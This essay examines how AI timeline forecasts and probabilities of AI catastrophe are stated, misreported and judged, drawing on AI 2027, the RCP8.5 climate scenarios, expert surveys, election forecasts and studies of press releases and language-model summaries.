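*AI 2027* had the merit of being concrete enough to check, unlike a vague warning. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the project had raised its estimate to 70–90% and recorded some misses, such as a prediction that China would have consolidated its AI companies by mid-2026.

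### The estimates since then

The authors' dates have since become earlier again. The table includes the January medians for comparison.

| Published | Whose estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median January 2035 |
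| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to code | Median mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| November 2026 | Six authors | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Six authors | AGI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which was mainly a response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. An author at 65% has a median no later than 2027, and one at 35% has a median after 2027. If AGI arrives in 2027, the date in the title will have been right, even though the authors were not confident of it in April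 2025.

The November estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials had implied that its earlier forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It decided to make all its forecasts from then on conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who stopped allowing for regulation would publish an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

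The full title of the November post adds *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. The addition leaves out the condition and the uncertainty, and "after all" suggests that 2027 had been a firm prediction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives the 35–65% correctly, then shortens it to "they predict superintelligence in 2027" in the next sentence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

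The title of the project's next big scenario, *AI 2040*, may cause a different confusion. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Someone who knows only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the project's forecast is now thirteen years later.

### How a high emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate scientists had a similar problem with a scenario that had almost no narrative. Around 2010, researchers agreed on four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) to use as inputs for climate models. Each is named after the extra heating it produces in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. It assumed a large population, slow technical progress and roughly five times as much coal use by 2100.

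Modellers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). This was partly because the other three pathways in the set came from model runs with climate policies, so researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction had only RCP8.5 to represent inaction. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who created RCP8.5, also contributed by calling it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case in their 2011 description of the pathway.

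Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst-case emissions pathway, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They argued that the policies of the time pointed to about 3 °C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 would require more coal than is recoverable by some estimates. They thought researchers could still use the pathway if they labelled it as an unlikely worst case.

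The replies disputed the substance and the importance of the criticism. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasted Hausfather's 3 °C with the 3–5 °C that people usually cite from IPCC projections. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not think the change would be very substantive. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues calculated that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions in RCP8.5 were within 1% of actual emissions, and that RCP8.5 was the best match for existing policies until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that projected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, maintained that RCP8.5 was neither problematic nor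 misleading.

A good match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because most of the growth in coal use comes later in the century. Schmidt's reply has held up less well. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that cited RCP8.5 as an example of misconduct by federal agencies. The order describes it as a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal, and notes that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. Hausfather and Peters had made both points five years earlier. In July five critics of mainstream climate science repeated the complaint in a report commissioned by the Department of Energy. The Environmental Protection Agency used the report to support its proposal to repeal the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. The label had given opponents an accurate criticism, even though plenty of evidence for climate change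 has nothing to do with RCP8.5.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of scenarios for the next round of climate model runs, and none has emissions as high as RCP8.5. They consider such emissions implausible now, given climate policies, recent emissions and the falling cost of renewable energy. That judgment rests partly on changes in the world since 2011, so it does not settle whether RCP8.5 was plausible then. The new scenarios have names such as "High", "Medium" and "Low", which describe the emissions without implying that any scenario is the normal course of events.

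### Scenarios as an aid to decisions

Scenarios are easy to misread, but whether a forecast would be better depends partly on what readers will use it for. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. Everyone used a software tool to explore many options, but the tool presented the future as scenarios to some people and as forecasts to others. The two groups explored the options similarly, but those given scenarios chose robust strategies, which perform well over the full range of possible futures, significantly more often. This seems to be largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

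That attention is worth having when the worst case is ruinous, but otherwise it can lead people to give up too much for safety. Suppose one strategy earns 100 in good years and nothing in bad ones, while a robust strategy earns 60 in both. If only one year in ten is bad, the first earns 90 on average, so choosing the second gives up an average of 30 a year. The experiment also compared sets of futures, so it is weak evidence for the value of a gripping narrative about a single future.

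Central banks have recently moved towards publishing several scenarios. In a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended adding alternative scenarios to the central forecast and dropping the fan charts that the Bank had used to show uncertainty. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Readers can quote the forecast and use the scenarios to see what might make it wrong.

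The Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, when nobody knew what tariffs the United States would impose. It published two scenarios and no central forecast. In one, negotiators removed most of the tariffs, growth weakened for a while and inflation stayed near 2%. In the other, a long trade war caused a recession and pushed inflation above 3% the following year. Readers had little reason to take either scenario as the bank's prediction, because the two were incompatible and the bank had endorsed neither. The drawback was that a business with only one budget to write could not tell which scenario to plan for. The bank could defend this because the outcome depended on political decisions that it had no good way to predict. An author who does have a probability in mind should not use a pair of scenarios to avoid stating it.

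### Choices for the author

Many people will see only the title, so it should not contain a date unless the author is willing to be judged by it. "AI 2027: a fast scenario" would have been nearly as catchy as the original and would have matched Alexander's description. Labels such as "baseline", "default" and "business as usual" also need care, because they all imply that the scenario will happen if nothing special is done.

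If the story is the author's best guess, its date should normally be the author's median estimate. An earlier date is reasonable when the purpose is to prepare people for fast progress, but then the author should say so. The author can also title chapters by the time since an event in the story, such as "Six months after AI automates coding" instead of "September 2027", and give the estimated date of that event separately. The AI 2027 team found that moving the dates meant rewriting the story. With relative dates, they would have had to change only one number.

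An author who publishes several scenarios should vary whatever is most uncertain. AI 2027, for example, could have included one story starting in 2027 and another starting in the early 2030s. Two scenarios are often better than three, because readers given three tend to take the middle one as the forecast. If governments act in several of the scenarios, there should be more than one in which they don't. Otherwise readers will treat the only one available as "business as usual", as they did with the climate scenario RCP8.5.

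The probability belongs on the first screen or page, above the story. It should be the probability of the main outcome by a given date, because the probability of the whole story is close to zero for any detailed scenario and tells readers nothing. With the authors' real estimates, the opening of AI 2027 could have read:

> We think 2027 is one of the most likely years for AGI to arrive, but it will probably take longer. Kokotajlo thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. The broad course of events below is our best guess. We included most of the details to make it concrete, and many of them are unlikely.

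Authors who revise their estimates should keep a public log from the day they publish. Each entry needs the date, the forecaster, the milestone, the statistic (mode, median or model output) and any condition. An announcement of a change should begin with the old and new values of the same statistic, followed by the reason, since otherwise reporters will find an old number for themselves. The AI Futures Project had all the material for such an announcement when it released its new model:

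> Kokotajlo's median for AGI has moved from 2028 to late 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to early 2035, mainly because we have improved how we model AI's effect on AI research. In our scenario, 2027 was the most likely single year, not a median, so it isn't comparable to these medians.

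## Publishing a probability of catastrophe and being judged on it

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him and put the chance at more than 10% over the next ten years. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported his number correctly. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's earlier date. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years implies about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

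### What the number has to come with

To interpret a probability of catastrophe, readers need to know what event it refers to and by what date, what the author assumes people will do about the danger, whose estimate it is, and whether it is a belief or the output of a model. Few published figures come with all of this information.

Several recent estimates, including Hubinger's, are about 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Others come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the views of a standing panel. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports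 AI models' answers to a question from a survey of researchers.

| Estimate | Event | By when | Assumed conditions | Whose estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 10% (CBS News) | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Not stated | One researcher |
| 10–25% (the treaty proposal) | Something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Not stated | Not stated | One chief executive |
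| Over 10%, for each of 18 risks (*Prioritization of Risks*) | A catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Business as usual | 272 experts |
| 10% (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | The median expert on a panel |
| 10% (*Large language models*) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not stated | Not stated | Language models |

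A financial loss of $150 billion would count as a catastrophe in the third row but in none of the others. The conditions matter just as much. When the 272 experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks they put above 10% fell from 18 to 5. The panel's 10% falls to 2% if AI progresses slowly. The summary in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's estimate, which would turn it from an overall probability into a conditional one.

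Reporters confused beliefs with a model's output when they compared old and new forecasts from the AI 2027 team, and forecasters can confuse the two as well. In the forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?*, the writer usually puts p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, at 50%, even though every future they can imagine in which AI development continues ends badly. The other 50% is an allowance for being wrong, but readers may think it means that half of the imagined futures turn out well.

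The Forecasting Research Institute made a related mistake in 2025. It asked experts what share of their fellow panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability of rapid progress. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to say this and still think it almost impossible that a majority would. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

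A complete statement takes only a few sentences. With invented numbers:

> I think there is about a 10% chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by the end of 2036. This takes into account the precautions I expect companies and governments to take; without them I would say 20%. These estimates are my own judgement and do not come from a model. My colleagues' estimates run from 1% to 50%.

### How the question moves the answer

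The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, had 2,778 respondents in 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about extinction in several ways, and gave each version of the direct question to different people:

| Question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
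| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Probability that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Probability that the long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability of extinction through loss of control cannot be higher than the probability of extinction from AI overall. Yet the median estimate for loss of control is twice as high. The conjunction fallacy may explain this, since naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference.

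A journalist could defensibly report this survey as "researchers put the risk at 5%", "researchers put the risk at 16%" or "about half of researchers see at least a 10% risk". The mean (16%) is much higher than the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median and mean as the first question did. The median better describes what a typical researcher believes. The mean suits a reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because that reader's probability should then be the average of theirs. An author should report both figures if there is room.

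Changing the audience and a few words can have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event about the danger gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the same survey. They picked from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to assume that nobody would intervene. The results don't show how much the audience, the answer format and the wording each contributed.

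Grace and colleagues acknowledge these problems. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but could bias the results. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other improbable events.

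### Whether such numbers should guide policy

An estimate can be stated clearly and still be unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use any published probability of extinction from AI when making decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If it bans the open release of AI models because of a 10% risk, it has to be able to explain the 10%. They see only three ways to do so.

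- *Counting similar cases.* Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. But extinction by AI has no close precedent, and animal extinctions or the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.
- *Deriving it from a theory.* Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody has seen, from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance.
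- *Relying on judgement.* Without cases or a theory, the estimate is a guess, and the guesses vary enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, said 0.38%. They had spent months trying to persuade one another.

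They argue that a good track record does not help, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by total score, someone would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

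Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because under some scoring rules the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited. They also worry that multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives seems to justify almost any restriction. They want governments to ignore averages from surveys of researchers and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They think forecasters can keep publishing estimates but should explain their reasoning.

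The argument about track records is weaker than it looks. Total scores are a slow test because most of the events in the example have probabilities far above 1%. Counting how often a forecaster's 1% events happen is much quicker. If none happened in 300 such forecasts, that would already suggest that 1% was too high, as with the bank agent's 300 transfers. The objection about similar cases still holds, though, because someone who is right about 1% events in politics may be wrong about AI.

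A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They say in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, which may be a good political principle but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

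The strongest reply is that a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would halve the chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.4%, and a government that refuses it is acting as if the chance were lower. A $100 billion precaution with the same effect is worth buying only if the chance is above 20%. If estimates of this disaster were as scattered as those in the tournament, most of the AI experts would support the first precaution and most would reject the second. A wide range of estimates can therefore be enough to decide on some precautions, though not on those with thresholds in between. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough number themselves when they object that an official's 15% estimate is about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic, as she called it, which implies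 a limit near 0.015%.

Another comment on the essay raises a problem that neither side has solved. A government needs to compare the risk with a policy to the risk without it, but the no-policy case is hard to define for AI because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. An author who gives both figures, such as the 10% and 20% above, at least provides the comparison a government needs.

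### Win probabilities and vote shares

Elections provide the best evidence of how the public treats a published probability, because many people see the forecasts and learn the outcome soon afterwards. On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance, The New York Times 15% and HuffPost about 2%. When he won, many people concluded that all the forecasters had been wrong, although an event with a 29% chance happens more than one time in four.

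A small lead in votes can mean a high probability of winning. If a candidate expects 52% of a two-party vote and the forecast has a standard error of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84%. At 53%, it is about 93%. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that people who saw win probabilities could greatly overestimate the leader's share of the vote, while people who saw vote shares were less confident about who would win. Its experiments also suggested that probabilistic forecasts reduce turnout.

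In a later experiment, *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 French voters just before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. Some saw the vote shares projected by The Economist's model, some saw each candidate's probability of reaching the second round, and some saw that probability expressed in words. Others saw a combination of these or no forecast. Everyone then predicted the candidates' vote shares.

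Voters who saw no forecast tended to overestimate Emmanuel Macron's vote share. Seeing projected vote shares lowered guesses by almost 5 points and made them more accurate. Seeing probabilities raised guesses by about as much, which made them less accurate, and widened the range of results people thought possible. The two effects cancelled out when people saw both formats, and forecasts in words made little difference.

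Probabilities can still be useful. Both formats helped people name the two candidates who would go through, and combining them worked especially well. But people did badly when they had to turn a probability into a quantity. Readers of "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" face the same task if they want to know how bad it would be, so an author should state the size separately, for example "a 10% chance of losses above $100 billion; our central estimate is $2 billion".

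### What one outcome says about a forecast

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a $100 million theft by an AI agent at 30%, and another puts it at 5%. A common way to grade them is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the theft happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the theft happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 30% |
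| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |

If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 30% will still score worse than one who gives a lower probability whenever the event doesn't happen, which is seven times out of ten. The more accurate forecaster reliably scores better only on average over many forecasts.

One forecaster gives a theft a 5% probability and another gives it 30%. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to be right should barely change their mind if no theft happens. That outcome had a probability of 95% on the lower estimate and 70% on the higher one, so the probability that the lower estimate is right rises only from 50% to 58%. A theft would be more informative. It is six times as probable on the higher estimate, so it would raise the probability that the higher estimate is right from 50% to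 86%. In 20 independent cases like this, the 30% forecaster expects six thefts and the other expects one. The probability of two or fewer thefts is under 4% if 30% is right, and 92% if 5% is right.

By the same arithmetic, Trump's victory in 2016 was about 15 times as probable on FiveThirtyEight's forecast as on HuffPost's, which is good evidence for the first forecast over the second. But it is only weak evidence about whether his chance was really 29%, as FiveThirtyEight estimated, or 50%.

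Readers may judge a forecast by whether the outcome falls within its range and overlook the probability attached to it. In *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), people read two forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One geologist gave a 50% probability of 4–7 km and another a 90% probability of 2–9 km. Both forecasts can be right, since they may describe the same distribution. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the first range and within the second, and rated how correct each geologist had been from 1 to 7. The first averaged 3.2 and the second 6.1. The first got no credit for having said that the water was as likely as not to end up outside the range. The second was rated as highly when the flood stopped at the edge of the wide range as when it stopped further in.

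An author who expects to be judged this way should publish the wide range with its probability beside it. Without the probability, a wide range makes the author sound ignorant. In an experiment by Teigen and colleagues, 88% of people thought the expert with the narrow range was more certain when no probabilities were given. When the narrow range was labelled 50% and the wide one 90%, 87% chose the expert with the wide range.

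Forecasters also seem more right after an event has happened if they used a positive phrase to describe its probability, as Teigen's oil-price example showed. So an author who writes "a 30% chance of a major theft" will probably look better after a theft than one who writes "a major theft is unlikely (30%)", although both forecasts get the same score.

A forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This clearly did not count, because the question specified "initial" release and Anthropic had already released both models.

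### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Authors sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look less competent. The evidence suggests that this effect is usually small, but that it depends on how they express the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants noticed the uncertainty in figures on subjects such as unemployment. A numerical range reduced their trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. The figures described the present, so the result may not apply to forecasts.

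Howe and colleagues (2019) tested forecasts in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate change projections*. Americans who read a prediction of sea-level rise with both a best and a worst case trusted scientists more than those who read only the central prediction. Adding just the worst case did not have this effect. The benefit also disappeared when readers were told that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Writers on AI risk often have to say that they cannot quantify the full effects, and they should say so, but they cannot expect readers to trust them more for it.

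Løhre and colleagues warn that wide ranges may undermine trust in climate scientists, but they measured this only indirectly. Participants compared the teams' trustworthiness, knowledge, models and competence on a scale from 1 (the wide-range team) to 5 (the narrow-range team). The averages were 3.3 and 3.5, depending on how the question had directed their attention, which is a mild preference for the narrow-range team. Participants did not see any probabilities or learn which team turned out to be right. Løhre and colleagues suggest giving a narrow range and a wide one together, though this makes the sentence more complicated.

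All three studies measured reactions before anyone knew the outcome. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, also measured them after a forecast missed. In its main experiment, people in the UK forecast inflation in an imaginary economy and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw a central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart with shaded ranges, and could revise their own. After learning that the bank's forecast had missed, they revised theirs again and then saw an updated forecast from the bank.

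Before the miss, people who saw a single line ended up only 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast for two years ahead than people who saw a fan chart. After a miss, people moved away from the bank's view, but those who saw a fan chart moved less. The difference reached 0.25 points when inflation had jumped well above the forecast and away from where the bank expected it to settle. Charts that covered 70% of outcomes limited this movement about as much as charts that covered 90%.

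McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an insurance policy. Its benefit may not last long, since the difference was no longer statistically significant once people had seen the updated forecast. The experiment also measured how closely people followed the bank, not whether they said they trusted it. Still, it suggests that stating a range does little harm in advance and helps when the forecast turns out badly. The single line also misled people in a separate test of chart formats, where half of the public thought it showed little uncertainty, although it contained no information about uncertainty.

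### The charge of crying wolf

Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe will see most years pass without one. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, has said that AI safety advocates have a crying-wolf problem, because companies keep releasing new systems and the world doesn't end.

How much a quiet decade counts against a warning depends on the probability the author gave. Suppose a critic thinks the chance of catastrophe in the decade is 1%, and a neutral observer begins by giving the author and the critic equal weight:

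| The author's probability | Weight the observer should give the author after a quiet decade |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If a deadline passes without a catastrophe, an author who gave a 10% probability has lost almost no credibility, while one who gave 90% has been more or less refuted. The charge of crying wolf is therefore fair against confident predictions with a deadline but has little force against moderate probabilities. Estimates without a deadline are harder to assess. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero. If Yampolskiy's 99% has no date, a decade without a catastrophe can't count against it, and critics may reasonably object to that.

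The table assumes that the observer learns nothing else during the decade. A decade without disaster would be much stronger evidence against the warnings if AI became superintelligent in that time. It would be weaker evidence if progress stalled, because most of the warnings concern systems more capable than today's.

Advocates reply that critics seldom quote a dated prediction that failed, and that many of the supposed false alarms were about something other than extinction. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as automated disinformation. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say until 2043 that he was wrong. That year's open letter calling for a six-month pause did not predict a disaster by any particular date. Asking for a precaution does not imply that the danger is probable. In the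 landslide game described earlier, players were right to evacuate at a risk of 10%, although nine out of ten such evacuations would be unnecessary.

Successful precautions can also look like false alarms. Programmers spent years fixing date errors before 2000, and many people now remember the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing. Advocates should be sparing in crediting precautions when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, because without evidence of what the precautions prevented, the same explanation would excuse any failed warning.

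Some of the criticism is deserved. Some advocates proposed strict controls on models above computing thresholds that released models had already passed without disaster. Such a proposal may be only a precaution, but people who hear it will assume its supporters expected the next model to be catastrophic. The supporters could prevent this by stating the probability that justified the threshold.

Critics also turn moderate estimates into confident ones. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) discusses Coxon's resignation under the heading "AI will kill us all", and later calls predictions that advanced AI will soon do so irresponsible. That complaint would be fair against someone who said it was certain, but Hubinger's estimate leaves a chance of up to 90% that it will not happen within ten years. The headline of Leong (2026),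 *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gives a date but no probability, so it will be easy to quote as a failed prediction if humanity is still alive in 2037.

Authors can reduce this risk by making a case that does not depend on the probability of extinction. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that security experts responded to the same resignation by arguing that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Authors can also publish forecasts of smaller events alongside the large one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Narayanan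 and Kapoor accept that forecasts of nearer milestones are useful. An author who makes a few dozen of them will have a record that readers can check while the larger question is still open.

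## Keeping the qualifications in headlines, summaries and quotations

Few people who hear about a forecast read the report it came from. Most see a headline, a post or a language model's summary, after several people and programs have shortened the original. The invented chain of retellings below starts from the bank forecast.

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | "We think banks have a 20% chance of dropping human review. The chance of an AI agent stealing more than $100 million by the end of 2029 is 50% if they do and 1% if they don't, or 11% overall." | Nothing yet |
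| Abstract | "If banks drop human review, there is a 50% chance that an AI agent will steal more than $100 million by the end of 2029." | The 20%, 1% and 11% are gone |
| Press release | "Dropping human review could let AI agents steal more than $100 million, researchers warn." | The 50% and the date are gone |
| Headline | "AI could steal $100 million from banks" | The condition is gone |
| Post | "Scientists say AI is going to rob the banks" | "Could" has become a prediction |
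| Model's summary | "Researchers consider large AI bank thefts likely." | "Likely" is new, and none of the researchers wrote it |

Down to the headline, each version is a reasonable shortening of the one before.

### From paper to news story

A paper can lose qualifications between its own sections. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six of the journals, the model rated the claims weakest in the discussion, which a model may be unable to read if the article is behind a paywall. Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones, because the aim was to learn how a model would interpret the wording.

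Much of the exaggeration in science news starts in press releases that scientists have approved, though scientists often blame journalists for it. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

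| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the release did | News stories that contained it, if the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from studies of animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

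Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. Depending on the type of exaggeration, 50–59% of them led to at least one news story, compared with 43–52% of the other releases, and chance could explain the differences.

This study was observational, so Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). For some releases, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a correlation. For others, they suggested a separate sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got neither.

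The effects were small. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the first intervention and 52% without it, and the other changes in the news were too small to distinguish from chance. But press offices rejected about 40% of the suggested caveats, and many releases in the control group were already cautious. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording. The main claims in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's claims did, and 39% when they didn't, though this comparison is only correlational. Neither analysis found that cautious releases got less news coverage.

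Even when a release contained an explicit caveat, only 20% of the news stories did. The 67% and the 20% measure different things, since a strong claim about an experiment also counted as a match. Still, they suggest that a qualification is more likely to be kept when it is part of the main claim than when it has its own sentence.

### Language models as summarisers and readers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping a quantity (so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients"), changing a finding from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The odds of such a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts and, for medical articles, nearly five times as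 high as in summaries by human experts.

Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in about 70% of cases, while the Claude models did not differ clearly from the originals. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate rose from 45% with a simple request to 60% with a request to avoid inaccuracies. The newest of these models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study also did not test whether models keep an "if" or a probability. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work in which model-written summaries of medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them vaguer.

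A model that replaces a number with a word in a summary may not use the word as its readers do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared models' readings of 17 probability phrases with those of 123 people. GPT-4's median reading of "likely" differed from the people's by 15 percentage points, but their median readings of "almost certain" were the same. According to Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn't Enough*, a university news story about the paper's published version, people took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, and GPT-4 took it to mean about four-fifths.

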